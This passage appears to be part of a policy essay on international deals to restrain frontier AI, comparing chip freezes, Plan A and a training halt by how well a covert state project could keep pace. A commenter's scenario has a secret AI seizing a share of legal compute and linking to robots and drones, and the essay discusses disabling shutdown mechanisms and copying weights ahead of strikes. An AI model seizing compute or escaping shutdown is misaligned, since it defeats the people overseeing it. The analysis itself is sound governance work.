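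This kind of fear probably deters a rush to build superintelligence more than it deters slightly exceeding the cap, which adds less danger. It also weakens the other side's threat to restart, as Gan's high-risk case shows. And a government may fear AI in general but still trust its own project because it thinks its scientists are more careful than its rival's.

Frightened governments have accepted inspection before. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke credits beliefs like this for states' willingness to admit international nuclear inspectors, whom they might otherwise have rejected as costly or as an intrusion on their sovereignty. This explains why states accepted monitoring, but not why they would refrain from cheating.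 Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the parties to an AI deal could not shut down each other's development, so their main reason to comply would be the damage a violation did to their reputation.

A country may benefit from a deal simply because it slows a rival. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that signing Plan A and running a covert project would be "a win for China no matter the outcome" because the deal would hold back America. The reader concluded that the team's figure of under 10 percent was far too low. But that figure is the chance that a covert project succeeds, and the reader's argument is about whether China would try one. China would also get the benefit of a slower America just by signing, and a covert project would put that benefit at risk, since America could return to full speed if it discovered the project. The argument does support suspicion of a rival's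 motives for signing.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Gordon Goldstein (2026) thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to blunt America's advantage and is unlikely to join a pause. Goldstein also quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on the temptation to defect: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic was nonetheless arguing for a slowdown that each side could verify.

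President Trump objects for a different reason. In September 2026 he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because America leads China "by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He did not mention covert projects in those remarks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies also regard the AI companies' safety worries as overblown or self-serving. McGuire comes closer to the argument about cheating, but he objects that nobody could verify Chinese compliance and does not compare the speeds of the two sides.

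If Trump is right about the size of the lead, America could more safely agree to a pause under Gan's model, because a larger gap takes longer to close. But China would have to agree too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to threaten to restrict trade to get China to negotiate. Gan's example has the same tension, since the follower is more tempted to advance secretly when it expects less from a race. A threat might get such a government to sign, but it would not remove that temptation afterwards.

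Those who favour negotiating accept most of the premises about distrust. Scher and colleagues say they made verification a key part of their draft because trust is lacking. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concedes that talks with China about pacing AI might look like "a fool's errand", but thinks it would be far more foolish not to try, given how fast AI is advancing. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures now, so that they can make a deal later if they want one. That recommendation fits Gan's results, because cheaper monitoring extends an agreement more than almost anything else in the model.

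How much this matters also depends on how long a pause must last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants developers to slow down without halting, and treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a third step whose compliance problems remain unsolved. A one-year pause would fit within the period in which restraint holds in Gan's main example. A two-year pause would need cheaper monitoring or a shared safety programme, and even a one-year pause would fail if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

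## The view that it depends on what the deal restrains

A deal can restrain chips, training runs, research or some mixture of these, and each choice leaves a covert project in a different position. On this view, whether a cheater could beat a restrained frontier depends on how much compute it has compared with lawful developers and how many new methods reach it from outside.

We can compare designs by starting each one from the ratio in the Plan A story, where the covert project has 1/400 as much compute as the lawful world. The ratio then rises under some designs and falls under others.

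### More chips, slower methods

Under Plan A, lawful frontier developers would advance mostly by adding chips, while regulators would hold back progress in methods, because methods leak more easily than chips. The AI Futures Project expects the duty to publish to slow research too, since a company gains little from a discovery its competitors can copy at once. The team expects some progress to continue anyway, because it thinks nobody can solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) without improving AI along the way. One commenter says that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

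In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson calculates how fast legal compute would grow. At the plan's growth rates, legal compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that stayed at 500,000 H100e would fall to 1/40,000 of the legal stock by 2033 and about 1/4,000,000 by 2040.

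This growth would leave a covert project further behind even if every idea leaked to it instantly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, having 30 times less compute than a leading lab is like being about three years behind in methods. If the lab's compute grows a hundredfold while the project's stays the same, the gap becomes 3,000-fold, which is like being more than seven years behind.

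The weak point is the methods that lawful developers may not use. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms if they publish them. The Consortium, the group of countries running the deal, then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A covert project can read about the banned methods and use them anyway. If together they cut the compute needed a hundredfold, they would cancel everything the lawful side had gained from new chips by 2033.

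### Fewer chips for everyone

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and the legal frontier would advance slowly through better software. The hidden stock of chips would then stay at about 1/400 of the legal stock. If every method leaked, the covert project would stay about three years behind in effective terms.

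Davidson concedes that leaks are a serious drawback and suggests partial remedies. Developers could improve their security and favour methods whose benefit grows with the compute used, so that a small project gains less from them. They could also design software and chips together, so that the best software runs badly on a cheater's hardware. Another drawback is that software progress may produce AI that reasons in internal codes people cannot read, while larger models of today's kind can reason in plain text that people can check.

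The main argument for starting with software is that governments could allow more chips later if progress through software proved too dangerous. Reversing a decision to allow more chips would mean destroying data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which their owners would resist.

A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposes a similar design called Plan A*, in which methods keep improving but governments heavily restrict the supply of chips. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. As Finke points out, a limit on compute alone does not stop better data and algorithms from improving AI, so Plan A* would not be a pause. The lawful frontier would keep moving, which by the earlier arithmetic helps it stay ahead, but it would also keep producing methods that a covert project could copy.

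Other proposals go much further. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* recommends getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. A commenter on Plan A says this could involve destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and the equipment for making those machines, then dispersing the engineers. The commenter thinks governments could police physical objects far better than ideas, and doubts that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than half.

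The same commenter expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine gives this some support. Another commenter dates the effort to about 2019 and cites a Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, completed a prototype in 2025. The government's target for working chips was 2028. Even on that schedule, one part of the supply chain would take nearly a decade, with the rest of the world's suppliers still in business. If the supply chain were actually dismantled, those suppliers would be gone too, though governments in an open race might spend far more.

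Dismantling the legal stock of AI chips would make the covert project larger relative to that stock. If governments destroyed 99 percent of the legal stock, the covert project's 500,000 H100e would equal a quarter of what was left. If they destroyed all of it, the covert project would have the largest collection of AI chips in the world.

How bad this is depends on whether the ratio is the right measure. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right about how soon a hidden project could build dangerous AI on its own, since destroying other people's chips does not speed it up. But the ratio affects what everyone else has built by then, and so whether they could defend themselves.

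### A halt on training and research

Scher and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt that would restrict how people use chips but not eliminate the chips themselves. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than sixteen H100 chips together outside a monitored site.

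These limits are consistent with each other. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. A covert project with 500,000 H100e could in principle reach the ban threshold in about half an hour. In a hundred days, it could complete a run more than 4,000 times the legal limit.

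The halt therefore gives a cheater a large advantage in training, even though its share of the world's chips stays small. Monitored data centres can still serve existing AI to customers, and factories can still make new chips as long as inspectors track them. But lawful developers may not use any of this compute to train a better frontier model, so they have almost none of the training compute that matters most for overtaking.

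The ban on research is partly meant to stop better methods from weakening the limits on compute. If such methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself, which would take nearly two years at that threefold rate. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than current ones.

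If the research ban holds, a covert project has to make its own discoveries. This is the halt's main advantage over Plan A in dealing with cheats. A commenter on Plan A suggests a milder way to get some of this benefit. Cleared researchers would keep working under secrecy rules, with Chinese officials stationed in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know about any powerful new algorithm and could secretly run it. Such secrecy would keep ideas from criminals and small companies, but not from the two states best placed to run a covert project.

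Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments keep the chips, a country that openly abandoned the deal might build superintelligence quickly, before others could intervene. It might need a decade or more if governments had instead decommissioned the chips and their supply chain. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can go on using current AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to limit it.

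Nate Soares, who works at the institute, prefers a shutdown to Plan A for a different reason. In comments that the blogger TheZvi reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. Someone who believes this would see continued legal frontier development as a threat in itself, and staying ahead of cheats as a poor reason to allow it.

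The table compares the designs, with the limits on compute split into their mildest and strongest forms.

| Design | Hidden compute compared with legal compute | New ideas a cheater can copy | Compute available for a race if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Falls from 1/400 to 1/40,000 by 2033 | Nearly all published methods, including banned ones | A hundred times the original stock by 2033, unless rivals destroy it |
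| Freeze on chips | Stays near 1/400 | Whatever leaks from lawful research | The original stock |
| Dismantled supply chain | Rises, perhaps until the cheater has the most | Few if research also stops | Very little for 10 to 20 years |
| Halt on training and research | Small share of chips, but far more frontier training | Very few | The original stock plus any new chips |

### Hidden chips after a long halt

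Daniel Kokotajlo raised the problem with compute-poor worlds in reply to the commenter who wanted to dismantle the supply chain. He thought dismantling it might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden GPUs might matter much more after a total shutdown.

His example is set in 2040. The economy has recovered from the loss of its chips, and talks about how to restart AI safely are making no progress. The covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years after that.

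At the historical rate of threefold a year, a tenfold to hundredfold gain is two to four years of progress. Kokotajlo's project therefore moves at between a fifth and two-fifths of normal speed, which is faster than the 2 to 16 percent that Gan's square-root rule gives for hidden chips. The rule used earlier for the intelligence explosion gives an even slower pace. If each GPU counts as one H100e, a project of this size would need about 49 years to make one year of racing progress. That rule may underestimate the project's speed while people still do most of the research, because the project would not yet need chips to run its researchers. Kokotajlo did not think the outcome of such a case was obvious.

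The commenter replied that building the smarter AI would not be enough. Unless the AI could quickly invent something like an unstoppable army of tiny machines, it would need robots to build better robots, then factories, chips and drones. In a world without advanced computers or robots, this construction would stand out, and other countries could bomb it.

Under Plan A, by contrast, much of what the AI needs already exists. The commenter imagines a secret AI that moves a few percent of the legal compute out of its rivals' reach, then connects to the robots and drones that the legal economy has built. With 20 billion H100e in the world by 2033, capturing 2 percent would give the project 800 times as many chips as it had hidden.

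This is a good answer to the claim that hidden chips would give a cheater little advantage under Plan A, but it leaves out the defenders. By the mid-2030s, the lawful side would have huge numbers of TED-AIs watching its data centres and networks. After a long halt, a secret AI would have less to seize, but the defenders would have no comparable AIs. The supply of replacement chips also favours dismantling, because a cheater whose hardware wore out would have no factory to buy or steal from.

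### Compute that someone could redirect

Chips built for permitted uses pose a further risk, because their owners could turn them to frontier development if the deal collapses. Davidson calls this redirectable compute "dry tinder" and objects that Plan A would accumulate an enormous amount of it while holding software back at the edge of an intelligence explosion.

On Davidson's reading, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold rise by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, so a year of progress would take two weeks. After the further rise by 2040, it would be about 600 times faster, and a year of progress would take less than a day. Anyone who broke the deal could also start using the banned methods at once.

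The later figure is probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take time however many chips a project has, such as an experiment that takes a week to produce results. To fit a year's progress into a day, a project would have to avoid almost every such delay at the first attempt. But Davidson's objection does not depend on a speedup of 600. Even an explosion lasting two or three months would leave much less time to notice a problem and respond than one lasting a year.

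If compute can be redirected, a state could also cheat by secretly misusing its declared data centres, which would give it far more computing power than any hidden warehouse could. Davidson warns that one project could reach superintelligence within a week this way, and that fear of a rival doing so would tempt governments to move first. The number of countries and companies able to try would grow throughout the 2030s.

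How much this worsens the overall risk depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If an uncontrolled explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the chance of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could create a danger that did not exist before.

The same compute also lets honest countries respond to a cheat, as the overtaken leader does in Gan's main example. A freeze on chips would make a collapse less dangerous, but it would also slow their recovery.

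### Data centres within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project would respond by ensuring that nobody keeps the extra compute if the deal fails. 80,000 Hours lists this reversibility among the plan's four principles. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them encrypted messages. If either country cheated, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

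The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. TheZvi describes it as a version of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), an earlier proposal for states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Each country would keep a reserve of chips that is not under threat, roughly equal to what it had before the deal.

Davidson doubts that it would work fast enough. If an explosion can finish in days, inspectors have to detect it sooner than that. A cheater might also copy its weights elsewhere before the missiles arrived, disable the shutdown mechanisms in advance, or fly in troops to defend the sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some data centres near America and others near China, neither America nor China alone could stop a European breakout, and Europe and China together could stage one that America could not stop.

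Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's fear of retaliation. Here that fear would protect the cheater, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's fabs and robot factories, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

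China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In 2040, under Plan A, it would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent. The protected reserves follow the pre-deal split of 8 percent for China and 80 percent for the United States. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. America, in turn, might be too willing to end the deal, since destruction would restore its old lead. If nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race much stronger than before the deal, which is Davidson's other main worry about the plan.

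Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of anyone who breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Governments may refuse even the milder version. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussions points out that leaders in Beijing or Washington would have to put their economy at the mercy of their greatest rival.

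The arrangement also does nothing directly about hidden chips, since nobody can bomb a site they have not found. But it limits how much those chips would help after a collapse. If China's protected reserve were 8 percent of 200 million H100e, it would hold 16 million, and a hidden stock of 500,000 would add only about 3 percent. Any lasting advantage would have to come from the models and methods the covert project developed before the collapse.

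## How fast AI methods improve when computing power is scarce

A covert project with a fixed stock of chips can advance only by finding better methods or copying them. Much of the disagreement about such projects is over how fast they could find better methods themselves.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and estimating how much compute a developer needs to reach it. The usual yardstick is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The gain from replacing an old method with a new one is then:

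gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, at the same loss

For some years the standard estimate came from Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. The threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use is close to the central figure.

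More recent work points to a lower number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill on a bias in such estimates. Models trained with more compute also tend to look more efficient, so some of the gain from scale is counted as a gain from better methods. Whitfill argues that correcting for this may cut the estimated total gain about tenfold, which would bring the yearly gain down to roughly twofold.

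At the frontier, though, progress seems to have sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal loss figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

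This doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and nobody can convert a fall in loss into a reduction in the compute needed without knowing the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. Better methods probably account for a good part of the fall in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research.

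METR has also estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself causes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If the doubling applied to methods alone, a 2.8-fold improvement each year would become about eightfold. A covert project couldn't count on that pace, because the AI systems that help with research need chips to run on.

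Estimates also differ because some measure how fast developers catch up to an existing capability, and others measure how fast the best developers move ahead. Catching up is faster because a team reproducing last year's best model knows that the result is possible, can often find out how others achieved it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. If frontier development halted, a covert project would therefore progress at the faster rate until it caught up, and at the slower rate afterwards.

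### Gains that grow with size

To find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They varied the activation function, the way the model encodes word order, the normalisation of signals inside the network, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5.

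Together, all the tested changes, including the move from the LSTM to its successor, the Transformer, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. This brings the total to about 76, which is 290 times too small.

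They suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger models. To check, they trained three families of models at a range of sizes: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with four later improvements reversed, and LSTMs. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, tiny by today's standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. In each family, loss followed a power law:

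loss − lowest possible loss = constant × compute^(−α)

A higher α means that extra compute helps more. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers' curves are almost parallel, so the later improvements save about the same fraction of compute at any size. The LSTM falls further behind as models grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Extrapolating to the scale of models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a multiple of 77.

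This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with the compute used. Gundlach and colleagues identify one more. Until 2022, the leading advice was to spend most additional compute on making models larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Using published formulas rather than new experiments, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the benefit of this change also grows at large scales.

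They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023. At that scale, moving to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, rebalancing data and model size gives 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together give only 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times larger than this total, but Whitfill's correction would bring it close.

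The extrapolation is long, since the largest experiments used only around a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 compute. If the difference between the two values of α is wrong by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tried. A greater worry is that few people have tuned LSTMs at scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became a main source of progress.

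Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, suggests that the scale-dependent share may be higher still. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it, and small models seem to stop improving early. Forethought admits that the evidence on this is only suggestive.

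Using an earlier version of the MIT figures, Forethought also estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so progress at that scale has been much slower since its arrival.

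| Estimate | Compute of the models compared | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Growing | 2.8-fold |
| The same, after Whitfill's correction | Growing | About 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Growing | 2.1-fold |
| Forethought | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 1.3-fold |

The last rate is slower than the improvement in chips over the same decade. None of these rates is a safe guide to the next few years, because each depends on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models show no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are twice as efficient throughout the series.

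### A covert project is not a small laboratory

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped big developers more than small ones. This would put a state's covert project at little disadvantage, because it would be small only by comparison with the largest companies. The 500,000 H100e in the Plan A story could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, some 300,000 times as much as the 2023 training run in the MIT analysis used. The project could therefore get almost the full benefit of every scale-dependent gain found up to then. A university department or a criminal group would be at a much greater disadvantage.

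For a state, the methods that matter are the ones nobody has found yet. Forethought notes that in *AI 2040* the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 10³² in 2035. That would be about 23,000 times what the covert project could manage in a hundred days. If lawful developers then found a method as scale-dependent as the Transformer, it would multiply their effective compute by a factor about fifty times larger than the cheater's, going by the α values above, even if the cheater knew every detail of the method.

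This eases one worry about Plan A, that a covert project would use methods the lawful side had published and then banned. Some methods work best at small scale, though, so the worry remains. For example, Forethought mentions a study of data filtering, where discarding low-quality training text helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Under a halt, scale-dependent methods favour the covert project. If nobody may lawfully train above 10²⁴ FLOP, the covert project is the only developer working at 10²⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, so the covert project would also be the only one able to recognise them.

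In return, a halt's limits would last longer. At Forethought's rate for fixed compute, the sixteen-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose would take more than four years to shrink below one chip, instead of under three. At the slowest rate in the table, it would take more than ten. Forethought concludes that the case for banning research as well as large training runs is weaker than it seemed. That conclusion may be too strong for this evidence, since both slow rates are for training runs thousands of times smaller than those monitored under the halt.

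Forethought is more pessimistic about Plan A's approach of holding back methods while compute grows. It argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold at today's scale, and researchers would almost certainly notice. If that is right, lawful developers under Plan A would progress faster than governments intended. This would defeat much of the plan's purpose, but it would also make it harder for a covert project to keep pace.

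The lower rates also cast doubt on Kokotajlo's example of 100,000 hidden GPUs after a long shutdown, in which the project's methods become ten to a hundred times more efficient in a decade. At 1.9-fold a year, the whole open field would need three and a half to seven years to achieve that with fixed compute, so the hidden team would have to work at a third to nearly three-quarters of the field's speed. That seems too fast for a team that can't recruit freely, unless AI systems do most of its research.

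### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A state that cannot get more chips can still assign more people, and later more AI systems, to improving its AI methods. This helps only if their ideas can substitute for experiments that would need more chips.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them could have been developed on eight H100 GPUs, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that required a lot of compute, the amount used doubled every year.

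Half of the innovations may provide much less than half the benefit, because most changes in the MIT experiments did very little. But the Transformer, which helped the most, took little compute to develop. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips far weaker than an H100. A covert project with 500,000 H100e could in principle run tens of thousands of experiments of that size every hour. The figure for the final run excludes failed attempts, but even a thousand of them would not have strained such a project.

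*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, which measures how readily a laboratory replaces one with the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above one, the two are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the work however much there is of the other.

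The study's two models give opposite answers about whether research staff can substitute for compute. In the basic model, they can. The second model accounts for the growth of the leading models by assuming that useful experiments have to be close to that size. Laboratories had far more compute in 2024 than in 2014, but each such experiment also needed far more. In this model, compute and staff are complements. The data cover only four companies and about a decade, which is too little to show which model is right.

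The conflict is about whether small experiments are informative. Barnett's list suggests that they often are, while the MIT results suggest that they mislead researchers about the methods that matter most at large scale. This may hinder a covert project less than the second model implies. The project's methods only have to work on its own chips, so it doesn't need to run experiments as large as those at the lawful frontier. As long as its stock of chips is fixed, the computing power needed for a full-sized experiment doesn't grow.

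Estimates of how compute affects the speed of progress reflect the same disagreement. If progress depended only on compute, a tenth of the compute would mean a tenth of the speed. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a sixfold slowdown is fairly close to that, while Gan's estimate of a 3.2-fold slowdown implies that good ideas matter more. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of restricting large experiments among the questions it most wants others to study, and says that governments may have to limit total compute if regulating AI methods doesn't work.

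### A method that needs few chips

All of these estimates extend past trends, which a completely new method might not follow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to reach superhuman capability on modest hardware. The commenter cites a similar argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. Byrnes points to the human brain, which learns from far less data than a language model and uses about as much power as a light bulb. He expects someone to eventually find an algorithm that learns like the brain, and thinks it would need very little compute.

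If this is right, chip counts are a poor guide to who would win. The commenter adds that compute is basically useless for the sort of research that Byrnes and some others do, and will probably remain so for decades. A government could pay fifty theorists in an ordinary office building to look for the algorithm. They would need almost nothing that a restraint deal controls during the search, and not much after they found the algorithm.

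A second commenter agrees with the team that breakthroughs of this kind have been rare, noting that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, close to the MIT study's 88 percent. That figure is based on what researchers found while building ever larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that work well on a few chips, so it is weaker evidence about whether such methods exist.

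The size of the leap is better evidence. Sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so training one of today's largest models on them in that time would require methods about 200 times more efficient. At the rates in the table, ordinary progress would take 5 to 20 years to get that far, and the result would only match a model that already exists. Byrnes's algorithm would have to improve efficiency more in one step than thousands of people did from 2012 to 2023, when all their improvements added up to less than a hundredfold at small scale in the MIT tests.

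A state's covert project needs a much smaller improvement in methods. It has about one-thirtieth of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal, and the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 77-fold at the scale of its day. Another discovery of that size would make up for the shortage, as long as no one else used it.

The MIT analysis contains one such discovery in eleven years. If these discoveries keep arriving about once a decade, and a hidden team does a twentieth of the world's research, the team has roughly a one in twenty chance per decade of making the next one. This estimate is crude, but it shows why it matters whether the deal allows lawful research. If it does, someone else will probably find the method first, and a cheater gains only if the deal then bars lawful developers from using it. Stopping lawful research would make discoveries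 less frequent, but the covert project would then be the most likely to make one.

One commenter doubted that efficient learning would be enough without a sufficiently large model, but withdrew the objection after noticing that Plan A lets compute grow while holding methods back. Under that plan, a single breakthrough in methods could make a very large number of existing chips much more dangerous. A covert project would have few of those chips but a strong reason to seize more.

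### How much a restraint slows honest developers

Whether a covert project could keep pace also depends on how much a deal slows honest developers. That slowdown varies with which part of their work the deal restrains, and a recent voluntary delay shows how small it can be.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

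The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

The effect is so small because the rest of the research continues during those six weeks. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their data and use existing models to write code. When pretraining starts in January, it uses what they have learned since November, so the new model arrives late but is better than the one they would have started then. The company permanently loses only the extra help that an earlier model would have given its researchers, and six weeks of slightly weaker help sets the company back by a few days.

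Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, which is a real sacrifice. But the date at which AI becomes dangerous depends on the whole research effort, which a postponed training run barely slows. The estimate also covers only the pause in pretraining. One reader of the announcement noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could matter more.

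*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes that after finishing a much more capable model, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and because it applies to every new model, the delays add up. If the 14-day rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four.

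Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for superintelligence and got similar results. The delay is about twice as long as the wait because weaker AI assistants slow down the work on each later model. Researchers can limit the delay by continuing to use the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

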